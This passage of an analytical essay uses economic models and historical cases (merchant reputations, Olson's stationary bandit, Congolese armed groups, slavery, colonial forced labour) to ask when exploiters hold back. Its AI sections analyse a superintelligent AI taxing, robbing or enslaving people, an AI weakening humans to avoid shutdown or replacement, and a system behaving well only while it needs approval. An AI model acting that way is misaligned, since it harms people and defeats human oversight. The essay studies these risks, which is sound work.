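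Greif also disagrees with Edwards and Ogilvie about Abun ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem. After people accused him of embezzling a Maghribi elder's money, Abun complained in a letter that his correspondent was ashamed to hear from him. By Greif's account, Edwards and Ogilvie believe that Abun faced his accusers in a court of law and that the harm to his reputation was secondary. Greif answers that the word they read as "court" is *majlis*, which could mean any place where people gathered. He also quotes the historian Jessica Goldberg, who concluded that Abun cleared his name but had little success in keeping or extending his network. If so, he lost partners because he had been accused, whether or not the accusation was true. This weakens deterrence, because people gain less from being honest if they may lose their partners anyway.

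The two sides disagree less than they seem to. In a later version of their paper, Edwards and Ogilvie accept that some traders formed a web of trusted associates who helped enforce contracts informally. Goldberg (2011) argues in *Making Reputation Work* that the business community helped enforce agreements as a group, though not in the way Greif proposed. Bernstein (2019) uses more than 200 letters in *Contract Governance in Small-World Networks* to explain the trade through networks of merchants.

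Reputation clearly mattered to these traders, but it is much less certain that it would have been enough without courts. They also depended on one another, since one merchant could trade on another's behalf. The case is therefore poor evidence about an agent powerful enough to manage without the group.

### Profiting from a reputation for harshness

Concern for reputation makes an agent treat others well only if a good reputation is the most profitable one to have. Some exploiters do better if people think they are ruthless.

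Economists study reputation with a model of a chain store that has branches in 20 towns. In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If it does, the chain can either share the market or start a price war.

| What happens | Store gets | Rival gets |
|---|---|---|
| Rival stays out | 5 | 1 |
| Rival enters, store shares the market | 2 | 2 |
| Rival enters, store starts a price war | 0 | 0 |

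Reinhard Selten pointed out in 1978 that the store's threat to fight seems worthless. The store will share in the last town because it has no later rivals to frighten. The rival in the 19th town can see that a fight there wouldn't deter the last rival, so it enters too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so the store makes 2 in each town, or 40 altogether. Selten found this hard to believe.

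In 1982 David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed that a little doubt changes the result. Suppose the rivals think there is a 1% chance that the store will always start a price war, whatever the cost. An ordinary store now has a reason to fight too, because sharing the market even once would show rivals that it doesn't always fight.

A rival stays out if it thinks the chance of a price war is more than half. In the last town, only a born fighter would fight, so the rival stays out only if it thinks the store is more likely than not to be one. With two towns left, a 25% suspicion is enough to keep a rival out, because an ordinary store may also fight to protect its reputation. The suspicion needed halves with each additional town, and with seven towns left it is 1/128, which is below 1%. The first 14 rivals therefore stay out, and the store makes 5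 in each of those towns without a price war. It can expect an average of 2 in each of the last six, for a total of 82 instead of 40.

Drew Fudenberg and David Levine proved a more general result in 1989. They considered a patient player that faces a long series of opponents, each of whom plays once and can see what happened in earlier rounds. If the opponents think there is any chance that the player is committed to a certain policy, the player can secure nearly as much as it would get by publicly binding itself to that policy.

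A rival enters the store's market only if it thinks a price war is no more likely than not. After a war, later rivals must at least double their estimate of the chance that the store is a born fighter. Six wars raise that estimate from 1% to at least 64%, and after that no rival enters. Compared with sharing the market, each war lowers the store's payoff by 2, and each town where the rival stays out raises it by 3. If there were always another town, any store with a discount factor above about 0.86 would gain by fighting six rivals at the start.

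In this case, patience helps the bully, but the same result can also favour honesty. A shopkeeper whose customers can easily go elsewhere does best by convincing them that he never cheats. Harshness is more profitable when the weaker party would be worse off refusing the stronger party's terms than accepting them. The chain store also benefits from facing each rival only once, because a rival that expected to meet it repeatedly could build its own reputation for entering however the store responded.

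### Selfish people and power at work

Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020), in *People with disagreeable personalities ... do not have an advantage in pursuing power at work*, tested whether disagreeable (selfish, aggressive and manipulative) people get ahead. Students at American universities had completed personality questionnaires before starting their careers. In 2018, on average about 14 years later, the researchers asked them about their influence at work, their control over subordinates and their rank. The first study had 457 participants. The second had 214 others, and 540 of their coworkers also rated their power and behaviour.

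Disagreeable people had gained neither more nor less power than agreeable people. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the association between disagreeableness and later power was 0.045 in the first study and 0.02 in the second, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. The association between extraversion and later power was about 0.25 in both studies. The result for disagreeableness was the same for men and women, and in more and less combative workplaces.

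The coworkers' ratings suggest an explanation. Disagreeable people were more intimidating, which was associated with having more power, but they were also less generous and helpful, which was associated with having less. The two effects roughly cancelled out.

The paper's title emphasises that selfishness did not help, but the results count equally against the view that selfishness holds people back. As Anderson and colleagues say, nasty people reached the top as often as nice ones. The evidence is limited because the research measured personality, which is only loosely related to exploitation, and most participants had attended elite universities. Only about a third of the people the team reached for the first study took part. Anderson cautions that the findings do not directly apply to electoral politics, although he expects that disagreeable politicians may also struggle to keep allies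 (Medical Xpress, 2020).

Gaining power is also different from using it. Anderson and colleagues cite earlier findings that power can make people more disagreeable, and that disagreeable people in power abuse their subordinates and put their own interests before the group's. Likewise, players in Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski's experiment were far more likely to extort partners they could replace.

We would expect this if reputation mainly restrains people who still need others' support. A junior manager needs colleagues to speak well of her, whereas a chief executive can often punish those who don't. Anderson and colleagues leave open whether disagreeableness helps people keep power once they have it. An AI system's good behaviour while it depends on people's approval is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave if it no longer needed that approval.

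### What reputation needs from an AI system

A bad reputation can harm an AI system only if others can recognise the system, learn what it has done and stop dealing with it.

AI models are harder to recognize than people, because an operator can offer the same model under several names, and copies with different instructions and tools can behave differently. In some ways, though, reputation should be more effective when a developer runs thousands of copies of one model at the same time. The copies share the same weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so one copy's misconduct is evidence about all of them. A copy that cared about the others' success would also have more at stake, since all of them could lose their work if it were exposed.

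Retraining an AI system can make an accurate record of its past behaviour misleading, because the new version may keep its predecessor's name and good reputation while behaving quite differently. Trivedi and colleagues note that AI developers can make changes in days that might take an organisation months, while people's habits and institutions take weeks, months or years to adjust. A system may therefore change before users have learned how it behaves.

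An agent that can change its name can limit its losses from exclusion. If the dishonest merchant could replace his ruined name for 15, he would profit from a fraud worth 20 even if he were certain to be exposed. People can defend themselves by trusting newcomers very little until they have built a record, which makes a good name hard to replace, but this also disadvantages honest newcomers. It would be better to attach the record to something harder to change, such as the company legally responsible for the system.

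On the other hand, an AI system's conduct could be much easier to inspect than a person's. An operator can record everything it does, and a tester can give a saved copy a thousand versions of the same opportunity to cheat, each with one detail changed. Hume's knave relies on knowing when nobody is watching, which a system can't know if it can't tell a test from a real opportunity. A more capable system might be able to tell the difference, though, and outsiders can run such tests only if the developer gives them access.

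If agents could read each other's code, they might not need reputations. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 how this could work in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player submits a program that reads the other player's program before it moves. Suppose one player's program cooperates with exact copies of itself and betrays everything else. The other player gets a payoff of 3 by submitting the same program and at most 1 by submitting a different one, so both can cooperate even if they never meet again. Today's large models are not transparent enough for this, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will do by reading its weights.

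Transparency would help bullies as well. The chain store might have to fight as many as six price wars because its rivals can't tell whether it is the type that always fights. An AI system that could prove that it would carry out its threats might never have to do so.

Even a complete record of an agent's past conduct is of little use to people who can't leave. Trivedi and colleagues argue that people who come to see an arrangement as illegitimate resist it, work around it or withdraw until it falls apart. But they also describe how people could lose the ability to withdraw, using the example of radiologists who come to rely on an AI system to read scans. Junior doctors learn from its annotations, and senior doctors lose skills they no longer practise. A hospital might then discover that the system was a bad bargain and still be unable to stop using it.

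## Why a lasting ruler takes less than everything

People who can neither retaliate nor leave may still hurt an exploiter by producing less, even if they don't mean it as punishment. A farmer who expects to lose his whole harvest has no reason to plant more than he can eat or hide, so whoever robs him next year will find little to take.

The economist Mancur Olson built a theory of government on this in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). He began with a puzzle from 1920s China, where warlords controlled much of the country, taxed people heavily and kept much of the money. Most people living under the warlord Feng Yu-hsiang apparently much preferred him to the roving bandits he fought, even though the bandits soon left and Feng robbed people continually.

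Olson argued that a roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind, because he won't be back and the next bandit would take it anyway. A stationary bandit settles among his victims, keeps other thieves out and takes a regular share, which he calls a tax. His victims can keep the rest, so they work and save, and over the years he collects more than he could by plundering and moving on. He also gains from preventing murder, and from paying for roads or anything else that raises output enough to repay him. Olson called this stake in the victims' total output an encompassing interest. He thought most governments of groups larger than a tribe began this way, and that stories about rulers chosen by their subjects came later.

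### How much the ruler takes

Suppose people produce 100(1 − *t*) a year when the ruler takes a share *t* of their output.

| Ruler's share | Output | Ruler gets | People keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 25% | 75 | 18.75 | 56.25 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 75% | 25 | 18.75 | 6.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

His revenue is 100*t*(1 − *t*), which is highest at a rate of one half. Above that rate, he loses more from the fall in output than he gains from the larger share. He also spends too little on his territory, because he gets just half of any extra output. He will pay for an irrigation canal, for example, only if it adds at least 2 to output for every 1 it costs.

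A ruling group that also earns income in the economy it taxes takes less, because taxes that lower output also lower that income. McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, proved that a self-interested majority in this position redistributes less to itself than an autocrat would, and that one with a large enough share of market income redistributes nothing. In the example above, a majority that earned a third of all market income would do best with a tax of 25%, and one that earned half or more would do best by taking nothing.

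The autocrat could instead promise to take nothing, wait until people had produced 100, and seize all of it. If nobody trusted him again and output fell to zero, he would have 100 once instead of 25 every year. With a discount factor of δ, 25 a year starting now is worth 25/(1 − δ), so the seizure is more profitable if δ is below 0.75.

Insecurity can have the same effect as impatience. Suppose a ruler has a discount factor of 0.9 and a 20% chance of losing power each year. He should value next year's revenue at only 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of this year's, which is low enough to make the seizure worthwhile. Olson argues that a ruler who expects a short reign gains by confiscating anything worth more than the taxes it would yield before his reign ends. Subjects therefore have selfish reasons to wish their king a long life and to want him to have an heir he cares about.

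They also have reason to doubt his promises, because no court can overrule him. Even a ruler who intends to take only half will collect less if people fear that he or his successor will take more. Olson concluded that autocracies rarely perform well economically for more than a generation.

*Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objects that much of this reasoning treats the ruler as roughly a profit-maximiser, and offers Stalin and Mao as counterexamples. Olson does allow for rulers who want military power and prestige, but he assumes that they need revenue to get them. A ruler who wants to remake society or destroy a class of people may be willing to lose the revenue. The theory predicts how a ruler will behave if he wants what his subjects produce, but not how many rulers want that.

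### Armed groups in eastern Congo

The main empirical test comes from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where the government lost control of large parts of the east and many armed groups taxed the population. *On the Origins of the State* (Sánchez de la Sierra, 2018) reconstructs the history of 239 villages and their 411 mining sites from 1995 to 2013. Surveyors interviewed households, trained local specialists to gather the history of each area, and compared the accounts.

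He then used two sudden changes in world prices. In 2000, speculation around the launch of Sony's PlayStation 2 pushed up the price of coltan, a mineral used in electronics, from $90 to $590 a kilogram before the price collapsed. Gold rose sharply after 2006. Miners carry coltan out in heavy sacks, which an armed group can easily stop and tax on the road, but a miner can hide a day's output of gold because it is so small.

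When coltan became valuable, armed groups fought over the areas that produced it. The share of coltan areas attacked rose by 65 percentage points in 2000, compared with 25 points for gold areas. The groups also settled at the coltan mines, taxed the output and provided protection. Doubling the American coltan price raised an index of these activities at the mines by 0.16 standard deviations. Doubling the gold price had little effect at the gold mines, but it raised a similar index by 0.33 standard deviations in the villages where miners' families lived. Because miners could hide gold, the groups could not tax it directly, so they sold permits to work and taxed the village food markets instead.

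Olson's theory implies that people are better off under a settled thief than under roving ones. Sánchez de la Sierra tested this by measuring welfare through cattle purchases, weddings and the number of people moving into a village. Welfare was 0.24 standard deviations higher when a militia controlled the village, and 0.32 higher when members of the Congolese army did, than when no armed group had settled there. It was not clearly higher under groups representing foreign interests.

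He attributes this difference to how much each group cared about the people it ruled. That fits the foreign groups, but the gain under militias came mainly from the regional ones, which households saw as legitimate in only 20% of cases. The data depend on people's memories of events up to about 20 years earlier, and armed groups chose where to settle. He tried to address the second problem with a peace agreement that made many groups leave after 2003, and again found a gain under militias and none under the main foreign group.

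This study shows that armed groups settle where there is more to tax, but it provides much less evidence on whether they restrain themselves because they expect to stay. *On the Ends of the State* (Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues, 2021), a working paper using the same data, examines that question directly by studying the FDLR, a notoriously brutal group descended from the forces that carried out the Rwandan genocide. By 2008 the FDLR controlled 18 of the villages in the data. It taxed all of them but hardly ever attacked them. It collected about $500 a year from each village in poll taxes alone, and took about $83 by pillage.

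In 2009, 30,000 Congolese and UN soldiers drove the group into a nearby forest. It could no longer tax the villages, but the army couldn't guard them well, so the group came back at night to rob the people it had protected. The share of these villages that it pillaged in a year rose from 5% to 34%, with no similar rise elsewhere. By 2011 it was taking about $800 a year from each village by pillage, more than its poll tax had brought in. This suggests that it had previously passed up quick gains to keep steady ones.

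Henn and colleagues found little sign that the group was punishing villagers or trying to reconquer the area. But the operation took away the group's ability to tax, so even a very patient group could only have pillaged. A cleaner test would shorten a group's expected stay while leaving it in control. In a later version of the study, they report that pillage did not rise where the state negotiated with rebels instead of attacking them, although negotiation encouraged new rebel groups to form.

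### A superintelligent AI as the ruler

*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) applies this reasoning to an AI far more capable than any human. The AI gives no weight to human welfare. It wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which it can buy or steal from the people who own it. Thompson considers four situations.

In the first, people can punish theft, and they will if they would lose less by punishing the AI than by letting it keep the zinc. If they would lose 10 from a theft and 6 from punishing it, the threat is credible and the AI buys the zinc. If they would lose only 4 from the theft, they won't punish it, and the AI will steal. The threat of punishment therefore prevents large thefts more reliably than small ones.

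In the second, the AI is too strong to punish, but people can move part of their zinc production to the territory of an equally strong rival. The AI can either steal everything or "skim", taking little enough that people stay. It never buys zinc, because it always does better by taking it. Thompson assumes that people leave for good after a full theft and that the rival takes less from them, perhaps because it needs less zinc or is more benevolent. If every AI took just as much, people would gain nothing by leaving.

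The third situation is closest to Olson's. One AI rules everyone, and people have no choices that affect the result. The AI can take everything once or tax people at a rate that keeps them producing. Thompson finds that it taxes if

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

Here S is what the AI gets in the period when it takes everything, T is what it gets from taxing in each period, and s is what it gets in each later period after taking everything. δ is its discount factor. The right-hand side is the immediate gain from taking everything rather than taxing. The left-hand side is the loss in the next period from the fall in output, discounted to the present. (The same condition decides between stealing and skimming in the second situation.)

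In the earlier example, S is 100, T is 25 and s is 0, so the AI taxes if δ is at least 75/100, or 0.75. If the AI could still take 10 a period from the ruined population, the threshold would rise to 75/90, or about 0.83. If it could take 20, the threshold would be about 0.94. If it could take 25 or more, no amount of patience would make taxing the better choice.

Thompson rules out the last case by assuming that T is greater than s. He argues that even an AI better than people at producing zinc would value their output, because it could use its computing power for something more profitable. The whole argument then depends on the AI having no cheaper replacement for human output.

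He also expects a superintelligent AI to be patient, since it has no natural lifespan and can keep backups of itself. But a ruler who expects to lose power next year has little reason to be patient, however long he could live. Developers now replace their AI models within months. A model that expected the same treatment and cared only about its own future would have a discount factor close to zero over longer periods, even if its files survived. An AI that had secured its position, or that cared about its successors' goals, would have more reason to be patient.

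Some AI safety researchers want to build systems that care only about the short term, hoping such systems will be less likely to seek power. Thompson warns that if such a system did become powerful, it would have no reason to leave people with anything.

In the fourth situation, the AI can take from people only once, so it has no reason to preserve their future output. Thompson adapts this case from the economist Peter Leeson's work on traders and bandits in west central Africa. The AI would steal any large stock of zinc, so people produce only enough for themselves and offer to produce more if the AI pays in advance. The AI must then wait for its zinc, and it pays if its gain from trade, multiplied by its discount factor over the wait, is at least what it would get by ignoring people. If trade is worth 10 to it and ignoring people is worth 8, it needs a discount factor of at least 0.8. People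 deliver what they promised because the AI would otherwise take what little they had.

In the fourth situation, people get the highest payoff in the model if the AI is patient enough to pay them, even though Thompson presents these situations as getting steadily worse for people. Under the patient ruler in the third, they lose part of their output every period and get nothing back. They do better against the AI with no long-term stake because Thompson lets them refuse to produce, a choice people in the third situation don't have. If the single ruler's subjects could all refuse to produce, it might have to pay them too.

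It is doubtful that they could. Each person would have to accept living at subsistence, and an AI strong enough to take anything it wanted might also be strong enough to force people to work, as slave-owners did. Thompson considers enslavement separately and argues that a patient AI would feed its slaves, give them medical care and educate them whenever this increased what it could extract from them.

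He concludes that an AI will steal without restraint only if people can't impose sanctions, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient. But his condition for taxing implies that a patient AI could also do so if it doesn't need what people produce, since it would have no reason to leave them the means to produce it.

### Restraint that is still exploitation

The ruler who takes half is still exploiting his subjects. They would refuse his terms if they could safely do so, and they keep 25 a year instead of the 100 they would have with no ruler and no other bandits. He gains only 25 of the 75 they lose. In this model, a patient ruler does worse if he confiscates everything or taxes at any rate above or below one half, so taking half is not self-defeating. Olson compares the stationary bandit to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, which is also a warning that a ruler may protect people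 in order to profit from them.

How much the ruler leaves depends on how sharply people cut back their work when he takes more. Suppose output were 100 times the square root of the share people keep, so that it fell more slowly as he took more. His most profitable rate would rise to two-thirds, bringing him about 38 and leaving them about 19. People who must work hard to survive may cut back very little, which makes it profitable to exploit them heavily. A ruler can therefore show restraint without treating people fairly, which fits the Congolese evidence. The FDLR preferred taxing villages to pillaging them for as long as it could, but the study of household welfare found no clear benefit from living under foreign groups like it.

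### Several exploiters at once

Olson's bandit settles down partly because he can keep other bandits out. Suppose two equally powerful rulers tax the same people, and each sets its rate without regard to the other's revenue. If each takes a third of output, neither can gain by changing its rate. Output falls to 33. Together the rulers collect about 22, less than the 25 that one ruler would collect, and the people keep only about 11. With nine rulers, each would take a tenth, output would fall to 10, and the nine together would collect 9.

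Patience alone doesn't solve this problem. If one of the two rulers cut its share to a quarter, output would rise to about 42, but its own revenue would fall from 11.1 to 10.4 while the other's rose to 13.9. If both cut their share to a quarter, each would get 12.5, but each could then gain by taking more. This is a kind of prisoner's dilemma, and they can escape it only if each can detect when the other takes too much and respond. Olson makes a related point about lobbies, which is that a group earning 1% of a country's income bears only 1% of the damage its demands do to the economy, so it has no selfish reason to stop until the cost to society is a hundred times what it gains.

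Now suppose two rulers have separate territories, and people can move freely between them. If both charge 50%, each collects 25. If one lowers its rate to 40%, it attracts the other's subjects and collects 24 from each population, or 48 in all. The other then has to lower its own rate, and the two keep undercutting each other. According to Sánchez de la Sierra, one Congolese armed group, which controlled 108 villages in 2017, set its tax on business turnover at 10% to compete with the state's rate.

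Whether exploiters overuse their victims or compete for them depends on who benefits when one exploiter holds back. If several exploiters can reach the same victims, the others take what it leaves. If each controls access to its own victims and the victims can move, holding back attracts more of them. Rivals that agree not to compete can behave like a single ruler.

AI systems could face either situation. Companies selling AI assistants compete for customers who can switch, so a company that treats its customers better may win more of them. AI systems that send fraudulent messages all rely on people's trust in the messages they receive. A fraudster who sends fewer messages only leaves more of that trust for others to use up, so even patient fraudsters have little reason to hold back.

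### When patience works against the weak

Thompson's single ruler can't lose power to his subjects, so patience can only make him treat them better. This changes if they might overthrow him. Suppose the ruler who collects 25 a year has a 10% chance each year of being overthrown, after which he gets nothing. He could permanently end the danger by breaking up his subjects' towns and seizing their tools, but output would fall and he would collect only 20 a year.

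With a discount factor of 0.5, the risky 25 is worth about 45 to him and the safe 20 is worth 40, so he leaves the towns alone. With a discount factor of 0.9, the risky 25 is worth about 132 and the safe 20 is worth 200, so he breaks them up. The two options are equally good at a discount factor of about 0.71. A patient ruler values his subjects' future output more, but he also loses more if they remove him. An AI that expected people to switch it off or build a stronger rival could have the same reason to weaken them early, even if doing so considerably reduced its own income.

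### Damage that comes late

The case for restraint also assumes that the exploiter notices in time that it is taking too much, but its income often falls only late. Suppose a ruler's subjects have 1,000 cattle, and the herd grows by 10% a year. He can take 100 a year forever. If he takes 200 instead, the herd shrinks, but his income stays at 200 for seven years. In the eighth year he takes the last 56.

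His subjects notice much sooner, because they lose a third of their cattle in three years and more than 60% in five. If he judged the policy by his own income, he would think it a success until it was too late to rebuild the herd.

The ruler could see the loss coming by counting the cattle, and an intelligent agent would probably think of doing so. But this gives him a reason to stop only if he will bear the loss himself and cares about it now. Doubling his take leaves him worse off only if his discount factor is above about 0.91. Even a more patient ruler might continue if he could move on to another valley when the cattle ran out. The people who can't escape the loss have the strongest reason to limit what he takes, but they may lack the power, and he may control what they know about the herd.

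More intelligence does not necessarily change this, because it also helps an agent find ways to make others bear the loss. Training can make the problem worse. If developers rewarded an AI system for its results over a few weeks, it would learn to take the 200, because its training would never reach the eighth year.

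## Who bore the cost of slavery, colonial extraction and conquest

An exploiter can profit from ruining its victims if somebody else bears the loss. Slavery, colonial forced labour and military conquest are good cases for studying this because historians have measured some of the victims' losses, the total losses and the exploiters' gains.

### What slaveholders earned

Well into the twentieth century, many American historians believed that slavery was failing as a business before the Civil War. Ulrich Phillips argued in 1905 that speculators had bid up the price of slaves until owning them was no longer profitable, and that white Southerners kept slavery going to preserve racial peace. Charles Ramsdell added in 1929 that slavery would have died out on its own within about a generation. If they had been right, slavery would have been a clear example of self-defeating exploitation.

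Sutch (2018), in *The Economics of African American Slavery*, describes how economists overturned this view. In 1958 Alfred Conrad and John Meyer calculated a planter's expected annual return on the price of a slave. They added up the value of the cotton the slave would produce and subtracted the cost of food, clothing, medical care and overseers. For women they also counted the value of their children, whom the owner could sell or put to work. The return on a man was 4.5–6.5% on typical land and over 10% on the best land along the Mississippi. The return on a woman was 7–8%. Other American investments returned 6–8% or less. Sutch's best guess from later research is an average of 6–8% across the South.

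These figures are good evidence that slavery was not failing, but they are a poor measure of how much owners gained from it. If an owner can take $30 a year from a slave's labour after paying for his upkeep, and buyers expect a 7% return, the slave will sell for about $430. If cotton prices fell and the owner could take only $15, the slave's price would fall to about $215, and the next buyer would still earn 7%. Sutch says this is why economists agreed that slavery could have survived a slump in cotton. A planter who bought at the full price had already paid the seller for the expected gains from exploitation, so his own return looked ordinary.

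Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman went further in *Time on the Cross* (1974), putting the return at close to 10%, according to Wikipedia's *Economics of slavery in the United States*, and calculating that slave farms in the South were 28% more efficient than free farms there. Critics, including Sutch, found many errors. Fogel and Engerman had measured efficiency by the value of crops in 1859, when cotton yields were unusually high and prices did not fall, which made farms that grew more cotton look more efficient. Gavin Wright found no advantage for slave farms once he compared farms with the same mix of crops. Economists never settled how efficient slave farms were, but both sides accepted that slavery was profitable.

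### Why a profitable system can be wasteful

The owners' accounts left out most of what slavery cost, because enslaved people bore it. In *One Giant Leap*, Hornbeck and Logan (2025) estimate that cost mainly by using the "value of a statistical life", which economists infer from the extra pay people want for dangerous work. If someone needs 150% more pay to accept an extra 1% chance of dying in a year, the implied value is 150 times annual pay. Hornbeck and Logan multiply the $40 a year that free farms in the South earned from labour per resident by 150, which gives $6,000, or $420 a year at 7% interest. They defend this measure by pointing out that many people risked death to escape slavery.

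Their figures for an average person, counting children as well as adults, work out like this:

| Dollars per person per year | Under slavery | After emancipation |
|---|---|---|
| Value of output | 60 | 40 |
| Worker receives | 30 | 40 |
| Owner receives | 30 | 0 |
| Cost to the worker | 420 | 40 |
| Output minus cost | −360 | 0 |

Output falls after emancipation because free people choose to work less hard than overseers had forced them to. Hornbeck and Logan assume that a free worker's pay exactly offsets the burden of the work. On that assumption, each person's emancipation costs the owner $30 a year and is worth $390 a year to the person freed, a net gain of $360. For 4 million people, the gain is $1.44 billion a year, or about 35% of American GDP in 1860. Owners' gains from slavery had equaled only 7% of the costs they imposed on enslaved people. Enslaved people received another 7% as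 food, clothing and housing, and the remaining 86% benefited nobody.

The $420 is very uncertain, so Hornbeck and Logan also give much lower estimates, the lowest of which counts only the harder work. After the war, landowners offered freed people roughly 2.5 times ordinary pay to work in closely driven gangs, and few accepted. This suggests that such work cost them at least $100 a year, which would make the gain from emancipation 3.8% of GDP. Sutch reports that historians have found little evidence that gang labour was common, so even the $100 may overstate how hard most people worked. But the $100 leaves out the whippings, the sale of children and the loss of control over one's life. At $100, the freed person still gains $70 for every $30 the owner loses.

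This waste gave the owner no reason to stop. If he had hired the same people as free workers, he would have paid $40 for $40 of output and lost his $30. He might have done better by selling people their freedom, since they valued it far more than any buyer valued them, but few could pay. Someone who borrowed $430 at 7% to buy his freedom would have owed $30 a year in interest. If he earned $40 a year, he would have had only $10 left to pay it, even if he lived as cheaply as he had under slavery. The law also restricted such purchases, and lenders rarely financed them.

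In *The Economic Geography of American Slavery*, Allen, Chen and Naidu (2025) model the 1860 economy, assuming that freed people can change occupation and move to another region. They estimate that emancipation raised the welfare of the enslaved by about 1,200%, lowered that of free workers by 0.7% and eliminated slaveholders' profit. Unlike Hornbeck and Logan, they estimate that total output rose, by 9.1%, because freed people left farming for manufacturing and services and moved to the North. In practice, most freed people stayed in the South for decades, and Hornbeck and Logan cite estimates that farm output in the slave states fell by a third between 1860 and 1880. But in both analyses, owners were better off with slavery.

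### How American slavery ended

A better argument that slavery harmed slaveholders is that it held back the South's development. In 1860, slaves made up nearly 60% of the capital invested in Southern agriculture. Sutch argues that because planters could build up wealth by owning slaves, they invested less in factories and machines. Southern manufacturing earned two to three times the return of Southern farming, yet only 6% of planters invested in it. Southern states also provided much less public schooling for white children than Northern states did, and several made it illegal to teach slaves to read.

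The South's income per head grew by 1.45% a year between 1840 and 1860, compared with 1.30% in the North. But much of this growth came from moving slaves west to better soil. Within the South's three subregions, income per head grew by only 0.82–1.28% a year. Immigrants settled mainly in the North, which threatened the South's share of seats in Congress. Sutch thinks this threat explains why Southerners insisted on extending slavery into the West. Southern states seceded after Abraham Lincoln won the presidency in 1860 on a promise to stop slavery's expansion. The South lost the war that followed, and the Thirteenth Amendment ended slavery in 1865 without compensating slaveholders.

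Slavery therefore contributed to the slaveholders' defeat, both by weakening the South and by giving them something they were willing to fight for. But it took the Northern army to defeat them, and by then slavery had lasted for more than two centuries and most slaveholders had died with their gains intact. The last generation probably would have done better by accepting limits on slavery. In 1862 Congress offered money to slave states that adopted gradual emancipation, and even those that had stayed in the Union turned it down. Defending slavery whatever the consequences was plausibly self-defeating for the slaveholders of 1860, though this is much harder to argue for their grandparents' generation.

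Hornbeck and Logan cite research showing that the children of the last American slaveholders recovered from the loss of slave wealth, helped by marriage and social connections. Politicians considered giving each freed family 40 acres of land, at a one-time cost of about 15% of GDP, but never did so. When Britain's Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833, it set aside £20 million for the slaveholders and nothing for the people they had enslaved.

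### Forced labour in Peru, the Congo and Java

Under a system called the *mita*, Spain forced more than 200 communities in Peru and Bolivia to keep a seventh of their men at work in the silver mines of Potosí or the mercury mines of Huancavelica from 1573 to 1812. Dell (2010), in *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita*, measured its lasting effects by comparing districts on either side of the mita's boundary. She used only a stretch of the boundary in southern Peru where the two sides had similar elevations and ethnic groups, and had paid similar taxes just before the mita began. If living standards change abruptly there, the mita is a likely cause.

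Dell found that households on the mita side consumed about 25% less in 2001, almost two centuries after the system ended. Stunted growth was also about 6 percentage points more common there among children aged six to nine. The consumption estimate comes from fewer than 1,500 households, and in her most flexible model it is too imprecise to rule out chance. The stunting evidence is firmer because it comes from the heights of more than 100,000 schoolchildren.

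Dell traces the gap partly to land. Spain restricted large private estates (haciendas) in the mita districts because their owners would have competed with the mines for workers. Outside those districts, powerful estate owners had secure property and lobbied successfully for roads, which small farmers still use. In the mita districts, Peru abolished communal landholding soon after the mita ended but gave peasants no enforceable titles, and outsiders confiscated much of their land. Dell is therefore comparing two groups who both lived under colonial exploitation, so her 25% estimate does not measure the full harm of Spanish rule. The estimate may also include the effect of migration, if the people who fled the mita were unusually capable.

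Spain used conscript miners under the mita for nearly 240 years. Like Olson's stationary bandit, it had some reason to limit what it took. Earlier mining ventures had wiped out much of the Caribbean's population, and the viceroy's officials calculated how many conscripts the mines needed before choosing which districts would supply them. Spain abolished the mita once it had depleted the silver.

King Leopold II of Belgium ruled the Congo Free State as his personal colony from 1885 to 1908. In 1892 he granted the rubber in two northern river basins to two companies, Abir and Anversoise, in which he held most of the shares. Each man had to deliver about 4 kilograms of dried rubber every two weeks, and in one area this took about 10 days out of every 14. Armed sentries took families hostage and whipped, mutilated or killed people who fell short. Historians estimate that 10 million people, about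 half the population, died in the Congo between 1880 and 1920.

In *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule*, Lowes and Montero (2021) made the same kind of comparison as Dell. Leopold's officials had drawn the concession boundaries along river basins before they knew much about the interior, so villages just inside and just outside were much alike. In surveys from 2007 and 2014, people inside the former concessions had significantly less education, less wealth and worse health. The companies had killed or replaced chiefs who resisted them. Lowes and Montero also surveyed 520 people in a border town about the villages their families came from. Chiefs inside the former concessions were 35 percentage points less likely to have been elected, and they did less to maintain roads and schools. People from those villages were more trusting and more willing to share, perhaps because they had to rely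 on one another when their chiefs failed them.

The companies made enormous profits, but they had nearly exhausted the wild rubber by 1905 and left the next year. Abir's contract ran for 30 years and Anversoise's for 50, so a long claim to the territory was not enough to make them conserve the rubber. One reason may be that their agents earned more for collecting more rubber, whatever happened to the vines. But it isn't clear that the haste was a mistake for the owners. After 1910, competition from plantations in Asia and South America helped bring down the price of rubber, so vines left for later would have been worth much less.

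Growing condemnation in Europe also helped drive the companies out, and Belgium took over the colony in 1908. According to Adam Hochschild's history *King Leopold's Ghost* (1998), Belgium agreed to pay Leopold 50 million francs, which it expected to raise from the Congo.

In Java, forced labour had a very different effect on later development. From about 1830 the Dutch made villages grow sugar cane for a network of factories. Dell and Olken (2017), in *The Development Effects of the Extractive Colonial Economy*, compared places near the old factories with places where the Dutch could plausibly have built one. According to the publisher's summary, *Colonial policies can result in economic growth* (2019), people near the factories are now richer and better educated, and their districts have more industry and infrastructure. Dell and Olken also compared villages on either side of the boundary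 of each factory's supply area. The villages that had to grow cane now own more land and have more schools, and their inhabitants have substantially more education.

The likely reason is what each exploiter had to build. Cane spoils soon after cutting, so the Dutch needed factories in the countryside and good transport. Other businesses could later use both. In the Congo, collecting wild rubber took hardly any equipment and the companies could ship it out by river, so they left little of use behind. Lowes and Montero draw the same contrast.

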